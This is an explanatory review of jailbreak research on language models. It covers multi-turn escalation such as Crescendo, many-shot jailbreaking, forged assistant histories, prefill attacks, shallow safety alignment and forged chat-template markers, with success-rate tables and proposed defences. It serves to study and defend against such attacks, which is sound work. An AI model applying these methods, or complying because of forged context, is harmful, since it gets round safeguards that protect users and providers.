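Developers can also train the model itself, which avoids the need for a separate filter. Zeng and colleagues found that existing defences left a large gap in protection against persuasion, and that three defences they designed to close it also helped against other kinds of attack. OpenAI's safe-completion training penalises harmful output however the user asked for it, so disguising the request should matter less. GPT-5's 6% on converted verse fits that, but the 42% for OpenAI's models in Galisai and colleagues'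 benchmark suggests that the protection depends on the style, or at least on the model.

Few of these tests measure how a defence handles harmless requests. Pratap and colleagues did not include this in their audit, and all the poems in Bisconti and colleagues' study carry harmful requests. A filter that blocked every poem would get a perfect score on those poems, but it would also block a student asking for feedback on a sonnet. To distinguish a good defence from such a filter, a test also needs harmless poems, stories and historical questions written in the same styles as the harmful ones.

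## How do attacks work across several turns?

At the temporal level, an attacker spreads a request over several messages, each of which may look acceptable alone. This can work because a chat model reads the whole conversation before each answer, while many filters judge one message at a time. If q is a user's message and r the model's reply, the reply at turn t is

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad H_{t-1} = [(q_1, r_1), \dots, (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})]$$

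A filter that scores only the latest message sees q at turn t and none of H.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 conversations with the publisher's reading assistant is an attempt to extract the ending of the detective novel. A filter blocks a reader when it calculates that an attempt is more likely than not. A reader sends four book-club questions, each four times as common in these attempts as in ordinary conversations. The odds of an attempt start at 1 to 99, and each question the filter takes into account multiplies them by four.

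| Question | Probability of an attempt, from this question alone | Probability from the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Second | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| Third | 3.9% | 39.3% |
| Fourth | 3.9% | 72.1% |

The conversation crosses the 50% threshold at the fourth question, though no single question comes near it. Of the readers blocked at this point, 28% would be innocent. The calculation also treats the questions as independent, but someone who asks about the first chapter may well ask about the last one for ordinary reasons, so real evidence would build up more slowly.

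### Escalating, splitting and referring back

In gradual escalation, each message asks for slightly more than the last answer gave. Someone asking about a murder mystery this way would start with the setting, then ask about the suspects and their motives, and only then ask about the night of the murder.

An attacker can also split a request into innocent parts. *Guarding the Guardrails* describes attacks that do this and later ask the model to recombine the parts. For example, a reader trying to get a model to give away the ending of a mystery novel might ask for a list of everyone who was in the house that night, then a list of everyone who leaves the village in the last chapter, and then the names on both lists. Neither list alone gives away the ending, and the reader can skip the last request by comparing the lists without the model.

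The attacker can also refer back to the model's earlier replies. Once the model has listed four suspects, the attacker can ask it to expand on "the third one". That message contains nothing a filter would flag, because the sensitive part is in the model's earlier reply.

### Crescendo

The best-known multi-turn attack is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It opens with a general question about the topic, and each later message escalates the request, mostly by referring back to the model's last reply. They compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" tactic, in which a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

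The researchers first ran the attack by hand, then automated it with GPT-4 as the attacker. GPT-4 writes each question using the target's latest reply, a summary of earlier replies and a judge's score. If the target refuses, the program removes the refused question from the target's history and tries another, up to ten times. The judge is also GPT-4, and a second GPT-4 check reviews its decisions because the judge sometimes labeled an answer as completing the task but did not mark it as a success.

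The main test ran each of 50 AdvBench requests ten times independently, with at most ten rounds per run. The comparison included PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking (explained below) and the Contextual Interaction Attack, which writes all its questions in advance.

| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, at least one run in ten | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, at least one run in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
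| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |

Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4 was 16 to 34 percentage points higher than those of the other methods. The paper's abstract gives this lead as 29% to 61%, which is the gap divided by Crescendo's own success rate.

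A smaller experiment shows how much the earlier turns can matter. Russinovich and colleagues tested a three-message conversation that got Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked about the history of swearing, the second about the history of that word, and the third for a paragraph using "it". They measured the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", the usual first word of this model's refusals. This probability was 99.9% after the full conversation but 17.3% without the first message. It fell below 1% when the third message named the word instead of calling it "it", even with the same earlier messages.

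The conversation history made the model willing to continue, but only when the user's own message did not contain the sensitive word. The semantic-shift attacks in the previous section exploit a similar weakness. This result comes from one mild request on one model, and the first word of a reply is a rough measure of the rest.

### People against hardened models

Researchers had meanwhile built defences that brought the success rate of automated single-turn attacks close to zero. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to test four of these defences on versions of Llama 3 8B. RR and Cygnet use "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to its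 internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer.

The red-teamers worked through an ordinary chat interface and could not edit or prefill the model's replies. Up to three people tried each of 240 requests. Each person had 30 minutes per request and could not see the others' attempts. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both accepted it.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks | Red-teamers |
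|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The automated-attack figures for Cygnet come from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt. DERTA had never resisted automated attacks well, so the contrast applies only to the other three defences. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and 92% of them needed more than one turn.

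The study can't show that the turns made the difference, because the automated attacks had one message and a fixed number of search steps, while the red-teamers had many messages, half an hour and their own ingenuity. No group of red-teamers was limited to a single message, though Li and colleagues suggest testing this in future. They also warn against reading the table as a one-to-one comparison. It does show that a near-zero success rate for automated attacks was a poor predictor of how often a skilled person would succeed.

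*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that automatic scorers rated 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on a circuit-breaker model as successful. The scorers were sometimes wrong, so the researchers also carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm that they worked.

The red-teamers' comments also help explain why Crescendo deletes refusals. Several said that after RR produced gibberish or LAT refused, they could hardly get the conversation back on course and had to restart from an earlier point. Once a conversation contains a refusal or helpful answers, another response of the same kind becomes more likely.

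### Many-shot jailbreaking

An attacker can also invent the helpful answers. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes one long prompt containing many made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, then adds the real request at the end. Our reader would extend the made-up transcript described earlier from five other novels to 200.

Many-shot jailbreaking became practical when models began to accept long inputs. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the limit rose from around 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023 to a million or more for some models by April 2024. The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input without changing its weights. Developers want this ability because it lets a user show a model a few sample translations and get more in the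 same style.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On a test of malicious requests, the share of harmful answers was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. The examples didn't have to match the topic of the request as long as they were varied, which helps attackers seeking dangerous knowledge, since they usually can't write correct examples of it.

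The relation between examples and compliance follows a power law. For n examples,

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

C sets how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start, α sets how quickly further examples change that, and K sets a limit that no number of examples can overcome. If C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 (values invented for illustration), the typical probability of the harmful answer is about 0.03% with one example, 14% with 16, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256.

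To defend against the attack, Anil and colleagues trained models to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts containing up to ten examples. This raised C but hardly affected α. In the illustration, doubling C to 16 means that the attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 61%. That may be enough if the model can't read a prompt four times as long, but otherwise the attack still works eventually. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so they needed fewer examples. Harmless tasks also followed power laws, which suggests that developers may find it hard to remove the weakness without damaging ordinary in-context learning.

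Changing the prompt worked better than changing the model. Placing a written warning about jailbreaks before and after a prompt with 205 examples cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals only reduced it to 54%. The researchers hadn't yet tested how the warnings affect ordinary use. Anthropic said in April 2024 that it had added mitigations to its own systems.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law on Llama 3.1 8B. But *PANDAS* (2025), which tested open models of about that size, found that adding examples did not consistently raise the success rate. It suggests that small models may make poor use of very long inputs, or that developers may have trained them against prompts with particular numbers of examples. The two results are compatible, because the probability of a given harmful answer can rise smoothly without the model producing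 such answers more often.

Many-shot jailbreaking does not fit neatly into the temporal level, because the attacker invents the earlier turns and may send only one message. If the attacker submits the invented turns through an API as separate messages with their own role labels, the attack becomes a forged history, which belongs to the protocol level.

### Automated attackers of 2025 and 2026

Since Crescendo, researchers have built many programs that conduct the whole conversation. Tempest, as *THRD* (2026) describes it, searches a tree of possible conversations, much as TAP does with single prompts, and keeps track of small concessions. RACE turns a harmful request into a series of harmless-looking reasoning tasks, and X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan, write and check the attack. The attacker can also be a reasoning model.

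The reported success rates are high. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports 86% over five turns and 35% in a single turn. But the programs had different budgets and different judges, so their rates are weak evidence of which is best. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five of them under the same conditions on 159 harmful requests. They first gave each program the settings from its original paper, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target, and then limited all of them to ten exchanges and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed.

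| Attack | GPT-5, original settings and judge | GPT-5, ten exchanges | GPT-5, ten exchanges and three judges | GPT-4o, ten exchanges and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% | 44.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% | 59.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 19.5% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% | 67.3% |

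The ranking changes considerably, with Chain of Attack falling from first place on GPT-5 to third and Crescendo, the oldest of the five, rising from last to second. Foot-In-The-Door barely needs the larger budget, but it loses most of its successes when the other two judges must also agree. Requiring all three judges to agree may also discard some real jailbreaks, so the lowest figures are probably a little too low.

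GPT-5 was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o, though the gap may reflect OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring as well as the model itself. The best attack in this test still worked against GPT-5 on a quarter of the requests within ten exchanges. Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's way of writing questions with X-Teaming's rules for revising them and starting again. The combined attack beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models, so even the better figures in the table are not an upper limit.

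### Do the turns themselves matter?

A multi-turn attack gives the attacker a long conversation history, several tries, and feedback after each try. An attacker can also get the tries and feedback without continuing one conversation, as PAIR does by starting a new one for each try. A fair test of whether multiple turns help must therefore give single-turn and multi-turn attacks the same number of tries.

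Making more attempts can greatly raise an attack's success rate, even without a conversation history. Hughes and colleagues got steadily higher success rates by resending altered versions of a single message, so *AutoAdv*'s comparison of five turns with one tells us little about the effect of the history. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by allowing each multi-turn attack one conversation of at most five turns and giving single-prompt methods, including PAIR, roughly the same number of calls to the target model.

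Russinovich and colleagues' results allow a rough version of the same check. One Crescendo run uses at most ten calls to the target and succeeded 56% of the time on GPT-4. Ten many-shot prompts also use ten calls, and at least one of them succeeded on 86% of requests. On Gemini Pro, the rates were 83% for Crescendo and 88% for the many-shot prompts. Within a limit of ten calls, then, the real conversation did no better than repeated single prompts. But each many-shot prompt contained about 100 invented exchanges, so the attacker sent far more text, and the model still read something that looked like a conversation history.

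Attackers can also compress a conversation into one message. *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) took the user's messages from recorded multi-turn attacks, left out the model's replies, and arranged the messages in a single prompt, for instance as a list or computer code. A program then searched for better layouts. Against GPT-4.1, 45% of 230 such prompts succeeded. The two layouts the program found did no better than the best simple ones.

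The compressed prompts contain none of the model's earlier replies, so their success can't depend on those replies. For a model like GPT-4.1, an attack may therefore work largely because of what the user asks and in what order. But Kim and colleagues didn't run the original conversations on the same models, so we can't tell from their data how much compression weakened the attacks.

Compressing a multi-turn attack into a single prompt may have made it much less effective on stronger models. In a second test with 500 prompts per model, about 65% succeeded on Qwen3-235B and 47% on Claude Sonnet 4, but none did on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Live multi-turn attacks sometimes succeeded on GPT-5 in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different requests and judges, but the more important difference is that a live attacker can react to GPT-5's replies, while a compressed prompt is fixed.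 Zhang and colleagues found that the way an attack writes its questions affected success more than its rules for revising them or for retrying. The two strongest attacks in their test wrote each question after reading the latest reply, while the other three planned their questions in advance.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) comes closest to isolating the effect of using several turns. It presented identical content either in one message or across several and found that the outcome could differ. Splitting the content did not always help the attacker, and protection against one form did not guarantee protection against the other. Together with the swear-word experiment, this is reasonable evidence that conversation history has an effect of its own. However, the large advantages claimed for multi-turn attacks seem to come mostly from feedback and extra tries.

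### Defending a whole conversation

The obvious fix is a filter that rereads the whole conversation at every turn, but this takes more compute. If all messages are equally long, the filter reads 55 messages' worth of text over a ten-turn conversation instead of ten.

Such a filter also needs suitable training labels. Many guard classifiers learn from examples labelled by type of harm, but *Guarding the Guardrails* points out that these labels are of little use for the early turns of an attack, which contain no harm yet. The researchers had 48 students attack an Italian language model and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by technique, so that a detector could learn to recognise how attackers steer a conversation. The conversations averaged about three adversarial prompts each, fewer than in a ten-round Crescendo attack.

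Results for conversation-level filters are mixed. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* found a language model acting as judge promising against multi-turn attacks, but only if it could understand the attacks and still let harmless requests through. The conversation monitor in Pratap and colleagues' audit missed most jailbreaks. Newer proposals include *THRD*, which requires no further training, and the input filter in *Attention-Aware GNN-based Input Defense against Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2025), which is built on a graph neural network.

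A provider can also end the conversation at the first sign of harm. Cygnet's chat interface does this when its circuit breaker triggers, but Li and colleagues' red-teamers used the API, which let them continue. They jailbroke the model on 169 of the 240 requests before the breaker triggered, and on another 17 only afterwards. Ending the conversation would therefore have prevented about 9% of the successful jailbreaks.

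A filter that checks the model's output doesn't have to judge innocent-looking questions. In Russinovich and colleagues' manual tests, Crescendo got the model behind Google's Gemini chatbot to comply with all ten tasks, but a filter on the finished answer caught two. An output filter can still miss a task whose parts are spread over several answers, unless it checks those answers together.

Providers can also detect attacks from the questions a model refuses. Crescendo removes these questions from the history that the model reads, but a provider that logs every request still has them. Repeatedly rewording refused questions on one topic is stronger evidence of an attack than any single question, though frustrated users with harmless requests also reword their questions.

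Stricter defences cause problems for these users too. Li and colleagues' red-teamers complained that the hardened models were unpleasant to use. One reported that even a simple question about what doctors do could make RR produce gibberish once its answer mentioned disease. In a long conversation, one such false alarm can spoil every later turn.

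## What happens when the attacker writes the model's earlier replies?

Crescendo takes several turns because the attacker has to get each helpful reply from the model before building on it. An attacker with API access can write those replies instead. The client usually supplies the conversation history, so the model processes a forged reply the same way it processes its own.

Suppose a programmer sends the publisher's reading assistant three messages. The first is the user's question about the detective novel. The second is labeled as the assistant's reply, but the programmer wrote it. It discusses the plot, says the assistant can name the murderer, and asks whether the reader would like that. The third, from the user, is "yes". A filter that checks only the user's messages would detect nothing harmful in a question about a book and a "yes", but the model has to continue a conversation in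 which the assistant appears to have offered to give away the ending.

Many-shot prompts sent as separate messages are forged histories too, and a prefill forges the start of the answer in progress.

### Why a model might accept a forged reply

Duan and Qian explain their attack with what they call the asymmetric safety alignment hypothesis. In the conversations that developers use for safety training, harmful material nearly always comes from the user, and the assistant's messages are the safe part. The model therefore learns a high value for

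$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{role} = \text{user},\ \text{content harmful})$$

but sees few if any examples in which something harmful appears under its own label and the right response is to disown it. Duan and Qian compare this to source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not where it came from.

The hypothesis is plausible, but their paper does little to test it. They attacked only a preview version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that generates images. According to the abstract, the attack had a significantly higher success rate than attacks through the user's messages, but the version dated 24 September 2025 shows only a few sample images, with no success rates and no count of the prompts. It also lacks the further tests they promised to isolate the cause, and its discussion section reads "Work in progress".

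The idea also had some precedent. *Virtual Context* (2024) had described getting a model to mistake an attacker's text for its own output. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits another 2024 paper with observing that harmful instructions work better in the assistant's text than in the user's. The 2024 paper also attributed this to one-sided training data.

### Measured results for forged histories

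Russinovich and Salem (2025), two researchers at Microsoft, had published such an attack six months before Duan and Qian. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* calls it the Context Compliance Attack. As in the example above, a forged reply ends with an offer, and the user accepts. They tried the attack on 18 models with 11 tasks, ran each task five times, and counted a task as done if any run produced the forbidden content. People checked all the outputs.

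The attack completed all 11 tasks on both sizes of Llama 3.1, six on OpenAI's o1, and none on either size of Llama 2, the oldest model family in the test. Most successes came on the first try. However, Russinovich and Salem don't report how the models responded to the same requests without a forged history. Some tasks were mild, such as a profane rant about inflation, and a few models might have done those anyway.

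Meng and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 520 AdvBench requests and the guard classifier Llama Guard 2 as judge. They built two attacks. In one, the forged history shows the assistant starting to answer, and the user asks it to continue. In the other, the model must first complete a word puzzle, so that the forbidden answer comes late in its reply. The table gives success rates for a single attempt, next to the best of four older attacks, including PAIR.

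| Model | Continuing a forged opening | Delayed answer | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.1% | 60.2% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 65.4% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.7% | 73.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.6% | 28.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.4% | 27.9% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 52.8% | 47.8% |

One of the two new attacks did best on eight of the ten models tested. With ten attempts and some rewording between attempts, the success rate reached 89% on Llama 3.1 8B and 82% on GPT-4o.

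These rates reflect more than the forged replies, because both attacks also replace the system prompt. Without the new system prompt, the first attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 57% to 1%. It fell to 14% when Meng and colleagues instead left out the last step, in which the user complains about the forged answer and asks for a better one. On Gemma 2 9B, removing any one part left the rate at about 80% or higher. The forged history clearly helps on some models, but we can't tell from the study how much of its effect comes from labeling the text as the assistant's.

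### The same instructions under two labels

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that website owners use to add a commercial model to their sites, usually for customer service. It found the plugins on more than 10,000 sites. Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser send some or all of the conversation history with each message, and nothing checked whether the visitor had changed it. All eight accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages. A visitor to one of these sites could therefore write the model's earlier replies, which normally requires an API key.

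The researchers tried this on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, to get each chatbot to reveal its system prompt. A plain request worked 1% of the time. Adding a forged message with instructions to reveal the prompt raised the success rate to 55% when the message was labeled as the assistant's and 56% when it was labeled as the system's. But the plain request didn't include those instructions, so the tests differ in wording as well as label.

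The laboratory tests covered 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model received the same instructions under different labels, ten times for each setting. The chatbot's job was to sell water bottles. The attacker wanted it to reveal its system prompt, write a short program, or send a message with a malicious link through the company's notification tool. A "hardened" system prompt told the chatbot not to do unrelated tasks or disclose its data.

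| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Instructions labelled as assistant | Instructions labelled as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Basic | 41% | 28% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Hardened | 38% | 0% |
| Write a program | Basic | 59% | 10% |
| Write a program | Hardened | 38% | 0% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Basic | 48% | 37% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Hardened | 67% | 38% |

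The hardened prompt completely stopped the first two attacks when they came from the user, but not when they seemed to come from the assistant. OpenAI's order of authority for gpt-oss ranks the assistant below the user, so a model that followed it would have given the forged messages less weight than the user's. Kaya and colleagues point out that developers train models to resist users who try to override the system prompt. Changing the label on a message takes it outside the cases this training covered, which is essentially Duan and Qian's argument.

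This is still indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because writing a program is harmless and a model may refuse to help with weapons more consistently than it follows a shop's rule against coding. The averages also hide large differences between models and between goals. Claude Sonnet 4 never complied with the first two goals, whether the message was labeled as coming from the user or the assistant, but it misused the tool in every trial with a forged assistant message and in none with a user message. Google's three models misused the tool almost every time under both labels.

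### Shallow safety alignment

Prefills have a different explanation, based on where in an answer the refusal happens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

A hypothetical example shows why training might stop there. The probability of a harmful answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training lowers the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, even if every later token's probability stays the same. A prefill removes this protection by supplying the first token.

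Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training rarely corrects this. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model produces, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

The researchers first tested the idea on base models, which have had no safety training. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with an apology and the words "but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. For Gemma 7B, it fell from 85% to 1%. A base model already continues a refusal once it has been started, so safety training can make a model look safe just by changing how its answers begin.

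To see whether real chat models rely on this, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers h to the same requests x and compared each chat model with its base model at every position k:

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big)$$

This quantity is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

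Prefilling showed the same pattern. The Llama 2 chat model refused nearly all of these requests when asked directly. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, it completed the answer 42% of the time. Extending the prefill to 40 tokens raised that only to 57%.

The theory also helps explain GCG, which searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely. It fits a result from Meng and colleagues, who found that models gave an agreeable opening a higher probability when some harmless text came before it in the answer, so they used a word puzzle to take up the first part of the reply.

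### Prefills on newer models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 kinds of prefill, with five versions of each, on 50 open-weight models. The 179 requests were mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an attack counted as a success only if two judge models both rated the answer harmful. For most of the leading models studied closely, at least one prefill worked on nearly every request. The exception was the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, at 75%. An attacker gets 115 tries at each request this way, but most models refused far more often when given the same number of tries without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 83% of requests at least once even without one. Larger models generally did no better than smaller ones from the same family.

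A generic promise to help succeeded on 20% of requests on average across six recent models. A promise that named the topic succeeded on 47%, and the best of the 23 kinds on 74%. The generic promise replaces the answer's opening tokens just as the others do, so it should have worked nearly as well if safety training affected only those tokens. Safety training therefore seems to affect more of the answer in recent models than it did in Llama 2, but not enough to reliably stop these attacks.

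Several reasoning models, which work through a request before answering, continued the prefill with harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count these as successes because the harmful material in the reasoning was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. With gpt-oss-120b, a prefill in the reasoning worked on only 25% of requests even with every strategy available, but the rate rose to at least 99% when the attacker made the model skip its reasoning. Skipping it also made the model worse at mathematics, by 10 to 54 percentage points depending on the prefill. That loss may not matter to an attacker who only wants facts, though the researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

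### Are the two explanations rivals?

Shallow alignment explains prefills well but forged histories less directly, because after a forged history the model starts a new message and could still open with a refusal. Something about the earlier text must make that opening less likely. Duan and Qian attribute this to the assistant's label, and Kaya and colleagues' results suggest that the label does matter.

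Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. In the text that models learn from, someone who has just offered to explain something usually does so when the other person says yes. If this is the cause, replies the model actually wrote should have the same effect as forged ones, and Crescendo suggests that they do. Forging would then help the attacker mainly by removing the need to get those replies from the model first. Researchers could test this directly by giving one model the same harmful text in a user's message, in an earlier reply and in a prefill, with everything else unchanged.

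Both explanations point to a shortage of training examples in which an assistant says something harmful and then corrects itself. Qi and colleagues focus on corrections partway through an answer, while Duan and Qian focus on corrections in the next message.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to fill the gap with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then an abrupt refusal r. Training raises

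$$\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

In half the examples k was zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the rest it ranged from 1 to 100. The Llama 2 chat model was fine-tuned on 256 of these examples, along with harmless instructions to preserve its normal behaviour.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
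| GCG suffix on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training only slightly reduced performance on a test of ordinary instruction-following, where the share of answers that beat an older OpenAI model's fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement against GCG is more interesting than the improvement against prefills, because the training examples contained no suffixes but did cover prefills of the kind and length tested. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) reports another way to spread safety across the whole answer, by adjusting the output as the model runs, but it tested prefills only on one-billion-parameter models.

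Training of this kind may protect against one forgery but not another. Meng and colleagues' first attack worked 57% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 0% on Llama 3.1 8B, and they suspect that developers had patched the weakness to prefills. But the delayed answer worked on the same Llama 3.1 model 65% of the time, and Russinovich and Salem's forged offer worked on every task. Still, training is the only one of these defenses that is part of the model's weights. Someone who runs an open model controls everything it reads and can remove any outside check.

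### Taking away the prefill

A provider of a closed model can refuse prefills, as Anthropic has done on newer models. According to the *Model Migration Guide* for developers switching Claude models, a request with a prefill returns an error on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Developers who used prefills to get a particular data format have to use an output format setting instead.

Removing prefills stops the client from writing any part of the answer, but it doesn't prevent forged histories. According to the error message quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a June 2026 post on a Google developer forum, the conversation must end with a user message, and a forged history normally does. Meng and colleagues designed their first attack as a substitute for prefilling when it isn't available. A single attempt succeeded only 13% of the time on GPT-4o, so removing prefills probably still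 makes attacks harder.

### Checking who wrote the history

The most direct repair is for the server to keep the conversation and accept only the newest message from the client. Russinovich and Salem recommend this but note the cost of storing every user's chats. They suggest signatures as a cheaper option. The server has a secret key s, and after each turn it calculates a tag from the key and the whole history H:

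$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{Sign}_s(H)$$

The client stores the history and the tag, and returns both with the next message. The server checks that they match before the model reads anything. Changing one word of an earlier reply breaks the match, and the client can't make a new tag without the key. The tag should cover the whole conversation in order. If the server signed each reply separately, a client could combine real replies from different chats.

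By September 2026 Anthropic was enforcing a limited check of this sort on some accounts. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a wider version, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, that applies to every account. If a program edits the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back a block of the model's reasoning from a later turn, the API returns an error. The check needs that block to be sent back, so it doesn't establish who wrote every message.

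Providers have a reason not to go further, since honest developers routinely rewrite histories. They shorten long conversations, move them from one model to another, and add invented replies as examples of good answers. A provider could require signatures by default and let approved customers edit, or it could mark unsigned replies and train the model to give them less weight. None of these studies has measured how well either approach would work.

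Most website chatbots have no need to let customers edit earlier replies, so the plugin's own server can keep the history, even if the model's provider accepts edited ones. Kaya and colleagues told all eight plugin makers about the flaw in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The maker of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the 8,000 sites, had moved the history to its server by December. Another maker said that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages" and only added a warning to its logs. Most of the others had taken no action by the time the study appeared. There were probably fewer exposed chatbots than sites, since only 125 of the 200 sites the researchers spot-checked had a working chatbot.

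Even a perfect signature can only show that the model wrote the earlier replies. It would not stop Crescendo, because the model does write the replies in that attack. But it would force an attacker to get each reply from the model, which gives refusals and output filters another chance to stop the attack.

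## How do role markers and tool calls become a route of attack?

Storing the conversation on a server stops a client from sending forged messages, but a user can still type text that looks like one. Suppose a reader asks the publisher's reading assistant who the murderer is. In the same message, she then types copies of the markers that end a user's message and begin an assistant's, followed by a promise to reveal the name. If the software encodes the copied markers as real special tokens, the model receives the same sequence it would if the assistant had made the promise. If it encodes them as ordinary characters, the model may still treat the promise as the assistant's unless it has learned that typed markers don't change the speaker.

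### Forging the markers

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, gave an early account of this weakness. Developers train a model to follow a fixed chat template, they point out, but nothing makes a user follow it. In their notation, a correctly formatted request is

$$x = b \oplus r_{\text{user}} \oplus m \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_{\text{assistant}}$$

where m is the user's message, b and e are the tokens that begin and end a turn, each r is a role label, and ⊕ joins the pieces. One of their attacks changes or leaves out b, e and r. The other adds an agreeable opening after the last r, as a prefill does.

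They tried both attacks on eight models with all 520 AdvBench requests. The table gives the success rates, as judged by Llama Guard 2. The Gemini and Claude interfaces didn't allow the first attack.

| Model | Request alone | Markers left out | Agreeable opening added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 12.7% | 36.4% |
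| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | – | 83.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | 8.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | – | 24.2% |

Leaving out Llama 3's role markers worked on 50% of requests, while replacing them with those of an OpenAI format worked on only 0.2%. This model's safety training carried over to unfamiliar markers much better than to text without markers. The same replacement worked on 38% of requests to Vicuna.

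These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and both attacks work less well on newer ones. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on four newer open-weight models, where they succeeded 26% and 29% of the time, about as often as asking directly (28%). Leaving out the markers requires an interface that accepts raw text, and most large providers have replaced theirs with one that takes labelled messages. The added opening fails because an online service puts its own markers around whatever the user types, so the real start of the assistant's message comes after the forged one. Two assistant messages in a row are rare in training data, and a model tends not to continue the first.

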